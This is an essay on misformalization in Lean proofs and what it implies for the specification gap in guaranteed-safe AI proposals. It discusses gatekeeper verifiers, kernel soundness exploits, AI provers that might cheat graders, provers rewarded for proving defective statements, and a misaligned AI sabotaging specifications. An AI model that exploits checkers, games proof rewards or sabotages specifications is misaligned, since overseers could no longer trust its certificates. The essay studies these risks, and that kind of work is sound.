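# Misformalization in mathematics as evidence about the specification gap in provable AI safety

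## What a machine-checked proof certifies

A misformalization is a statement in a formal language that fails to express the claim its author intended. The term comes from mathematics, where people, and increasingly AI systems, translate theorems into languages that a computer can check. Misformalization also matters for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for proving that an AI system meets a formal safety requirement. Such a proof can be flawless even when the requirement is wrong, and mathematicians already have considerable experience with this problem.

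A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof by mechanical rules. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Most of the recent evidence concerns one proof assistant, Lean. Its users draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community reviews, so someone stating a theorem about metric spaces does not have to define metric spaces first. Mathlib is the largest library of formal mathematics available, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean.

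### From an English sentence to a checked proof

Take the sentence "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n". A Lean user might write it like this:

```
theorem sub_one_lt (n : Nat) : n - 1 < n := sorry
```

`Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers. The part before `:=` is the formal statement, and the part after it should be a proof. Here `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. The open problems in *Formal Conjectures* all end in `sorry`, which solvers try to replace with a proof.

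Nobody will replace this one. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction on them stops at 0, so that 8 − 20 = 0, to take an example from The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers*. At n = 0 the formal statement therefore comes down to 0 < 0. The English sentence had no such trouble. A reader who counts from 1 never meets the case, and a reader who counts from 0 takes 0 − 1 to be −1, which is indeed less than 0. So a true sentence has turned into a false theorem, because of a convention that is nowhere visible on the line. (Division has one too: 5 / 0 = 0.) The user can repair the statement by adding the hypothesis that n is positive:

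```
theorem sub_one_lt (n : Nat) (h : 0 < n) : n - 1 < n := by omega
```

This is exactly the original claim if the natural numbers start at 1, but if they start at 0, it is better to state the claim over the integers. `omega` is a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof, in this case by arithmetic.

Lean processes the line in stages, which The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is much simpler and leaves nothing implicit. During this step, it determines which subtraction the minus sign stands for and runs `omega`, which outputs a complete proof in the core language. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks the proof, then determines what the proof establishes and compares that with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a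 guide to writing a kernel, explains that the kernel is kept small so that people who want to believe a result need to trust only the checker, however complicated the search for the proof was.

| Step | Who or what does it | Does the kernel check it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the intended claim to an English sentence | The author | No |
| From the English sentence to a formal statement | The author, or an AI translator | No |
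| From the formal statement to the core language | The elaborator | No |
| From the core-language statement to a proof of it | A person, a tactic or an AI system | **Yes** |

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces much the same path for the problem sets on which developers test AI provers, and it too treats only the kernel's check as certain. When Nowak (2025) asked on the Lean community's chat whether the elaborator counts as trusted code, one answer was no, because the kernel rechecks the proofs the elaborator produces. But Henrik Böving added that the elaborator could still mistranslate a statement. The kernel would then check a proof of the mistranslated statement.

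The false theorem above at least causes a nuisance, because every attempt to prove it fails. Now suppose that a programmer wants a guarantee about a shop's stock: when a clerk takes one item from a shelf holding n items, the number left is never negative. The programmer writes:

```
theorem stock_ok (n : Nat) : 0 ≤ n - 1 := Nat.zero_le _
```

In ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 ≥ 0 is false when the shelf is empty. In Lean, when n is a natural number, the statement is always true, because subtraction on natural numbers gives a natural number and every natural number is at least 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the statement does not rule out the error the programmer was worried about, a clerk removing an item that is not there.

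A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the same claim as the informal statement it stands for, and `stock_ok` is not faithful. In *Formal Conjectures* a misformalization is any formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one, and the word "intended" carries weight there. The contributors sort these errors by where they come in. Sometimes the informal text is accurate and explicit, and the formalizer gets it wrong. Sometimes the text is accurate but leaves out detail, as "n − 1 is less than n" leaves out where the natural numbers begin and whether a subtraction may lead outside them. And sometimes the informal text itself is not what its author meant, in which case a perfect translation still misses. (Misformalizations also differ in their effect. A weakened statement follows from the intended claim without implying it, and a vacuous one is true only because its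 hypotheses can never all hold.)

A specification is a formal statement of a requirement that a program, a device or an AI system has to meet. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what the people relying on it intended. For example, `stock_ok` allows an empty shelf, which the people relying on it did not intend.

### A flawed checker

A file that passes Lean's checks can still mislead a reader in three ways. The checker may have a bug, the proof may establish a different statement from the agreed one, or the agreed statement may not mean what was intended. In *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new announcing a registry of Lean proofs, Terence Tao asked for a similar set of checks and said they are not trivial, especially for readers without Lean expertise.

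Bugs in the checker drew the most publicity in 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was spurious, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, from which any statement can be proved.

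The forum user skybrian reproduced much of the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define new kinds of data as "inductive types", which can take parameters and nest inside one another. While handling nested types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If a parameter appeared in none of the type's fields, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A hostile author could put ill-formed material there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught this, so an attack had to send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, and the kernel now checks those arguments as well. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could be exploited even against Comparator, the strictest checking tool that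 Lean's developers offer.

An independent kernel called nanoda, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. But a week-old copy of nanoda still accepted Kumar's file, because the file also exploited a separate nanoda bug that the maintainer had only just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

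Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22 in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The August release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), lists two soundness bugs that could affect Comparator users who ran no external kernel, one of them the Collatz bug. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing by AI.

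The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of flaw. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Anthropic's formal proof of it in Lean runs to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a proof short enough for a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a string. By the function's logical definition, a one-byte piece taken from an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the entire string. Lean's `native_decide` tactic lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not.

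The kernel was not at fault. The proof explicitly assumed that the compiled code was right, and Lean lists this assumption as an extra axiom when a user checks what the proof depends on. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

A kernel's verdict is not final, because the kernel itself may have bugs. Checking a proof with a second kernel helps, since an attacker then needs a bug in each. A flawed kernel also has an unmistakable symptom, a proof of `False`, which anyone can look for without knowing what any mathematician meant, whereas misformalization has no symptom that general.

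### A proof of something else

A sound kernel will accept a correct proof of an irrelevant theorem. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warn that it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's syntax is also flexible enough for an author to redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that lookalike Unicode characters can also fool a human reader, even when the material is logically sound.

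Comparator deals with this. The party who wants a proof writes a challenge file containing the agreed statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party, whom nobody has to trust, sends in a solution file. The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next, and the repaired theorem `sub_one_lt` can serve as the challenge:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a closed-off area with tightly limited rights to write to the disk, and exports the contents to a plain format. The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code.
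2. It requires the theorem in the solution to be identical to the one in the challenge. A submitter who has proved n − 1 ≤ n fails at this point.
3. It requires every definition on which the statement depends to be identical too. A submitter who has quietly redefined `<` to mean "less than or equal to" fails here, although the theorem looks the same on the screen.
4. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the challenger has not permitted, normally all but the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. This catches `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom, and it would catch the Fermat proof from Trail of Bits.
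5. It replays the whole solution through the kernel from scratch, and through nanoda as well if the user wishes, whatever the submitter's own copy of Lean reported.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) relies on this procedure to grade AI systems on 68 open problems because a system might try to cheat. Agreement in advance has also helped with famous results. When OpenAI announced its proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force, the Lean version used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only imports, labels and notation. Readers therefore did not have to wonder whether OpenAI had chosen a convenient wording.

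### An agreed statement that means the wrong thing

If the shop's programmer puts `stock_ok` in the challenge file, any solver can send back the one-line proof, and it will pass every check. Comparator compares the solution with the challenge, but it can't check whether the challenge states the intended claim, because that claim exists only in the programmer's head and perhaps in an English sentence. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore lists human error in the challenge file among the assumptions that remain even under what it calls the gold standard of checking.

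In an example from Lean's documentation for Comparator, a challenger wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The challenger leaves a blank for the answer and asks for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. The challenger expects "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and trivially prove the equivalence. This meets every formal condition without telling the challenger whether the hypothesis is true. For challenges with such blanks, the documentation prescribes an additional verifier, possibly a human one.

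Adamczewski and Bloom also rely on human reading for their trust in the formal statements. They name the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as the things that remain trusted after a proof passes, but the procedure starts from "our trusted Lean statement". They took 50 of their statements from *Formal Conjectures*, whose contributors review one another's work. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website the problems come from, read each translation to check whether it matched the original problem.

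A safety guarantee for an AI system has the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that a verifier certify that a system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The specification has the same role as the challenge file in Lean. If it permits something its writers meant to forbid, a system that does that thing can still receive a valid certificate.

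## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals assume about specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to meet the kind of standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear plants, by stating a bound on the risk and supplying evidence that others can check. They argue that testing alone can't provide this evidence, because testers may miss the inputs on which a system fails. Their framework adds a mathematical argument that consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which ideally supplies a formal proof.

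### The definition

A system counts as guaranteed safe under three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

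An appendix puts this into symbols. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the right probabilities, especially where people are involved. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which a verifier V computes or estimates. The tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ is a guaranteed-safe system if the verifier's result lies in a permissible range.

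Suppose that π controls a kitchen robot, ψ(π, m) is the probability that the robot burns somebody within a year, and any probability below one in a million is permissible. If the verifier proves an upper bound of one in ten million, π meets the specification under m. The guarantee holds even if the household was just as worried about cuts, because nothing in the tuple represents what the household wanted. The first condition of the definition requires the specification to reflect what people will accept, but the verifier doesn't check that condition. The specification can also refer only to what the world model represents, so if m has no variable for heat, ψ cannot refer to burns.

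Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of "harm" using a causal model in which every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 and the context supplies a default utility. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For example, a diagnostic system recommends a drug and the patient partly recovers, with utility 0.6, when another drug would have achieved 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.5. Somebody has to choose the default, and a proof that the system never causes harm is just as valid if they choose badly. They call the definition a starting point and admit that implementing it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

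### Levels of specification

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety an approach would provide "if successfully implemented". World models run from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10, with formal proof at level 9. The kitchen robot in the last column is an illustration that does not come from the paper.

| Level | Kind of specification | For a kitchen robot |
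|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | A panel watches the robot and rates its safety |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The arm stops when the force on it passes a limit |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts | The knife stays 30 cm from any person, and a neural network decides what is a person |
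| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit | Hundreds of formal rules on heat, blades, weight and so on, all read by people |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take substantial effort | A full formal definition of injury, and a rule against causing it |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same document would serve for any robot |

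The proviso "if successfully implemented" matters because the scale assumes a faithful specification. A level 6 specification that defines injury incorrectly could be worse than a modest but correct level 3 rule.

Level 5 is the closest to current practice in mathematics, where AI increasingly writes formal statements and people read them. Building the specification from parts lets auditors review it piece by piece, but sound parts can still combine into a bad specification. The shop's theorem `stock_ok` used only the natural numbers, subtraction and "less than or equal to", all standard definitions in Lean. An auditor could approve each definition and still miss that together they make the theorem true of an empty shelf. Auditors would also have to read the top-level statement with the definitions in mind.

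Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automated controllers, but that specifications get harder to write as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, and people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. An easily measured proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach.

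### Claims with a counterpart in mathematics

Their optimism about specifications rests partly on help from AI. AI systems could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones and generate cases on which two candidates differ. In the shop example, one candidate could be that `n - 1` is never negative when n is a natural number, and the other that it is never negative when n is an integer. At n = 0 the first is true and the second is false. The programmer can then decide whether a clerk may take an item from an empty shelf, without needing to read Lean. But if one AI system writes both candidates and misreads the requirement the same way each time, they will agree on every case and the error won't show. Mathematicians now have AI systems that translate statements into formal language and others that criticise formal statements, so researchers can measure how often each goes wrong.

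Dalrymple and colleagues also say that concrete specifications make democratic oversight easier, since outside observers and regulators can audit and discuss them. Parties who do not trust one another could check a system against a specification they can all read, much as inspections make nuclear treaties possible. This assumes that people who read a formal specification can tell what it means, and that more readers catch more errors. Many experts have read public collections of formal mathematics, and the errors they missed are on record.

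The boldest claim appears in the discussion of the verifier. The authors want an AI system that can reason at an expert level about mathematics and programs, and they outline a way to train one that they credit to the computer scientist Christian Szegedy, a co-author. It goes roughly like this:

1. Index the existing mathematical and computer science literature, formal and informal.
2. Have language models extract statements and definitions from it and translate them into a formal language. The first training data come from translations that people have verified and from cycle-consistency training, which rewards a model when a statement survives translation into the formal language and back.
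3. Train a prover on existing formal proofs.
4. Train the translator and the prover together. The translator proposes formal statements and the prover tries to prove them, with the informal proofs as hints.
5. When the prover succeeds, and the formal statement is useful for proving other statements in the way its informal counterpart is, count it as a correct transcription and train the translator on it.

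The fifth step treats proof and usefulness as evidence that a translation is faithful, with no person reading it. Requiring a proof filters out some errors. The unrepaired `sub_one_lt` is false, so a sound prover would never prove it and the loop would discard it. The loop would also discard a faithful translation of any theorem too hard for the prover. But `stock_ok` has a one-line proof, so only the usefulness requirement could exclude it. A lemma weaker than its original will often fail to support the theorem that depended on it, and then the loop catches the error. But the loop's translator also produced the formal version of that theorem. If it weakened both in the same way, the weak lemma may be enough to prove the weak theorem. The training may even encourage this, since easier statements are more likely to be proved.

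### Keeping people in charge of the specification

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a more radical proposal that powerful hardware would run only code that carries a proof of its compliance. They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. AI may do most of this, but they want the specification to stay "in the hands of humans", with AI helping to make sure that people have specified every property they want. AI may also write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". A checker can be tiny, and they mention one of 300 lines that can check proofs in all of standard mathematics.

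In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro considered code and proof the two really hard steps. They suggest starting with specifications much simpler than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as a requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they call quite easy to write formally. That seems right, but a thief with a stolen password would meet the requirement, because the stolen credentials are valid. A better example comes from their discussion of critical infrastructure, where they report that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A launch system with that code could fully satisfy the specification "no launch without the valid code".

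Steve Omohundro has since described the arrangement as a gatekeeper between an AI system and the world. The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands, and it may compute anything, but it has to submit a proposed solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine secure hardware doing this for drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI, under rules they call provable contracts. Further contracts would govern changes to those rules, and a contract at the highest level might encode basic human values.

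The gatekeeper works much like Comparator, with physical actions in place of theorems. It has the same limit, because a capable system searching for a proposal that meets the specification may well find one that harms people anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. That argument applies only to a property someone has already written down, so it can't help with choosing the right one.

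### Objections and replies

In a 2024 critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can define the most important harms precisely enough. His example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, so a rule against false content would let it through, and the chatbot's developer cannot know where an answer will end up. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied to the critics in early 2025 that specifications don't have to capture human preferences as a whole and can instead be conservative and specific to a context, defining which states of a system are acceptable.

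Unlike a weakened statement, a conservative specification implies the intended requirement, and it also forbids some harmless things. For example, the shop could let clerks take an item only from shelves that hold at least five. This is a good answer for systems whose states people understand, and Ammann's examples are power grids and supply chains. Ammann largely concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable because natural language is so open a domain. The defence is therefore narrower than the original proposal, whose examples include a medical adviser and a household robot that ensures no harm comes to humans.

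The dispute over DNA synthesis gives an example of a conservative specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesize anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that a precise prediction would require simulating a whole body for years.

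Ammann proposes a narrower test. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, one would compare each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This test is stricter than necessary, because it would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it would still miss some harmful sequences. Dickson had pointed out that somebody might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, which doesn't require a viral protein. Ammann also describes further layers of defense, including a store of antibodies and a monitoring system. Omohundro instead proposes that the machine check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. Checking whether a sequence is on the list is trivial to formalize, but the board then has to judge which sequences are safe.

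Hatfield-Dodds would probably say this moves the problem around, which is his general objection to the framework. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and distinguishes four layers with a difficult gap between each and the next: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. Anyone offering a proof relative to a world model and a safety specification must still convince him that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dickson makes a related point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. One analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk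 in Mars missions to software.

One of Ammann's replies is that the verifier can often check recoverability instead of safety. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network too complex to analyse, runs the system while a simple backup controller is kept ready. The verifier checks only whether the next couple of steps would leave the system in a state from which the backup could return it to safety. If not, the backup takes over. This greatly reduces what the verifier has to prove about the advanced controller. The specification gap remains, though, because people still have to decide which states count as safe.

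Ammann's other reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that different people can audit them. By contrast, when a company trains a chatbot on a written list of principles, it is unclear how the list affects the chatbot's behaviour. Ammann accepts that being explicit does not close the gap between intention and specification. Threat modelling and formal specification also seem compatible, since a security proof needs a stated threat model. The important disagreement is whether writing a requirement formally makes its mistakes easier or harder to find.

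In 2024 there was good evidence that AI would improve at proving theorems, but Dickson saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification, which come earlier and which he considers harder. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a formal model, look for gaps and inconsistencies, and show people surprising implications or counterexamples. People would remain in charge, because under full automation the AI system could make mistakes in the specification, or sabotage it if the system were misaligned.

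### Guaranteed-safe AI in 2025 and 2026

More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists guaranteed safety by design as one line of research and describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions. But it states that current models and methods do not allow strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Proponents of guaranteed safety were involved in the document, which Tegmark, Bengio and Russell helped to plan and to which David Dalrymple contributed. *Singapore Consensus* also separates verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system meets the actual need. Under validation, it calls for scalable ways to find loopholes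 in specifications, for instance by having people or AI systems attack them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. By November 2025, ARIA had stopped the strand meant to develop specialised machine-learning systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for formal modelling and verification.

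ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was based on the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which progress had falsified. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now technical adviser.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out the programme's revised thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is more direct about specifications than the 2024 framework, stating that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore spends part of its money on tools that help people state what they want, move between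 informal intentions and formal text, and audit the result by looking at edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other work concerns how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risk. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

Progress on proofs has been quick. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. Proof was one of the two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro found really hard in 2023. Specification, the step they reserved for people, is now a larger share of the remaining work.

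ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The funding page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme also invites teams to build security-critical software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated threat models. A separate red team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds and the proof is sound, the fault must lie in the specification or the assumptions behind it, so these attacks will test the part of the guarantee that the verifier cannot check.

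## Why a valid proof does not reveal a wrong statement

Trying to prove a wrong statement does not always reveal the error. It did for the false theorem `sub_one_lt`, but `stock_ok` has a one-line proof despite being wrong. The outcome depends on how the formal statement, F, relates to the intended claim, I.

### Five relations between F and I

| Relation | Does a proof of F establish I? | Would failure to prove F expose the error? |
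|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: each implies the other | Yes | There is no error, so failure means that I is hard or false |
| Stronger: F implies I, but I does not imply F | Yes | Perhaps, if F is false and somebody looks for a counterexample |
| Weaker: I implies F, but F does not imply I | No, only a part or consequence of I | Rarely, because F is usually easier to prove than I |
| Vacuous: the hypotheses of F can never all hold | No | No, because a prover that finds the contradiction can prove F at once |
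| Unrelated: neither implies the other | No | Only by luck |

In classical logic a true statement follows from anything, so any two theorems imply each other. The table therefore uses "implies" in a narrower sense. F implies I if somebody who does not yet know whether either is true could get from F to I by a routine argument. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) counts F as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Taken literally, this definition makes every proved theorem a faithful translation of every other. The paper's software partly avoids this because it stops trying to prove each implication after 30 seconds.

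It is also easy to misjudge whether an error makes a statement stronger or weaker. Omitting part of the conclusion makes a statement weaker, but omitting a hypothesis makes it stronger, since it then has to hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omitted content, including missing hypotheses, leaves a statement weaker and easier to prove. One of their examples does omit part of the conclusion: the problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, and the Lean version contains only the inequality. They illustrate missing hypotheses with a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version does not require the vector space to be finite-dimensional. They consider the requirement essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include. A proof of the Lean version would therefore establish the original exercise.

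Their vacuous example comes from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. An early version of one problem expressed the condition that N is the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no number below N is a period. But 0 is a period of any sequence, because shifting by 0 places changes nothing. No positive N can therefore meet the requirement, and a prover can exploit the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

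### Three versions of one theorem

A standard theorem of analysis states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Mohammad and Sheikh give three Lean versions, which look like this in ordinary notation:

```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
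    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version A is the faithful one. There is a point x in K at which f is at least as large as at every point y in K. (It is faithful if the author was thinking of real numbers. In a topology course, "compact set" could refer to a set in any topological space, and then A is a weakened statement.)

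Version B omits the hypothesis that K is nonempty. The empty set is compact and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point x, so B is false. B is the more literal translation, since the English sentence doesn't mention nonemptiness either. B is stronger than A, so a proof of B would also prove A. No such proof exists, but a failed proof search doesn't show why it failed. A person or program that looks for a counterexample will probably try the empty set early.

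Version C swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", so x may now depend on y. For each y, we can take x = y, since f(y) ≤ f(y). The complete Lean proof is `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩`. This proof does not involve maxima, and the same argument works for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh call C unrelated to the theorem, but strictly it is a weaker statement, because the x in A works for every y.

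A prover given all three versions can return valid proofs of A and C and no proof of B. The kernel accepts both proofs.

### How proof selects for errors

The trouble gets worse when people look only at the statements that a prover has managed to prove. Suppose that 1,000 formal statements stand for difficult claims. In 900 of them the translation is faithful, and the prover succeeds on 3%, which is 27. The other 100 are so much weaker than intended that it succeeds on 90%, which is 90. All of these numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a proved statement is faithful:

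P(faithful | proved) = (0.9 × 0.03) / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.027 / 0.117 ≈ 23%

Before the prover ran, a randomly chosen statement had a 90% chance of being faithful. A statement with a proof is now much less likely to be faithful than that. Statements without a proof are more likely to be faithful, with 873 of 883 faithful.

The result depends heavily on the 3%. If the prover instead proves a share p of the faithful statements and everything else stays the same, the formula simplifies to p / (p + 0.1).

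| Faithful statements that the prover proves | Probability that a proved statement is faithful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 3% | 23% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 91% |

The effect disappears at 90%, where the prover does equally well on both groups and a proof is no evidence about faithfulness. Above that, a proof is slightly reassuring, and more so if some of the errors produce false statements like B, because no sound prover will prove those. Suppose 100 of the 900 faithful statements were replaced with false ones. If the prover succeeded on 90% of the true statements, weakened or not, 89% of the proved statements would be faithful, compared with 80% of all the statements.

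Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark provides measurements for the easy end of the range. It contains more than 2,000 pairs of English and Lean statements in areas that Mathlib covers, and they deliberately introduced an error into over half of the pairs. One baseline method flags a statement as wrong if a short automatic search cannot prove it. The method flagged 3% of the faithful statements and 41% of the wrong ones, so the search must have proved about 97% and 59% respectively. (Their abstract attributes the 41% to type-checking, but their results table gives 11% for type-checking.) If one statement in ten were wrong, a proof would raise the probability that a statement is faithful from 90% to about 94%. The search probably proved so many faithful statements because Mathlib already contains many of these theorems, and one of the search's tactics looks them up. The method caught 62% of the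 errors involving hypotheses but only 18% of those involving types. This fits the table of relations, since a statement with a missing hypothesis is often false.

Proving the formal version of a textbook theorem is weak evidence that the theorem was translated correctly, but an unexpectedly quick proof of an open problem should raise suspicion that the problem was mistranslated.

### Search under reward

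Developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards the prover whenever the checker accepts a proof. On a set of hard problems, a disproportionate share of the reward will come from those with defective formal statements, so the prover practices whatever works on them, such as looking for contradictory hypotheses.

A system that also writes the formal statement has more opportunities to prove a wrong one. Suppose that a claim is beyond the prover, that each attempt at translating it has a 10% chance of weakening it, and that the prover has a 90% chance of proving a weakened version. Each attempt then yields a proof with probability 9%. After 20 independent attempts, the probability of at least one proof is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%, and any proof found is of a wrong statement. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the system keeps whatever it can prove,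 and in this case it can prove only mistranslations. Real attempts are less independent, since a translator tends to repeat itself, but training that rewards successful proofs makes the mistranslations that lead to them more frequent.

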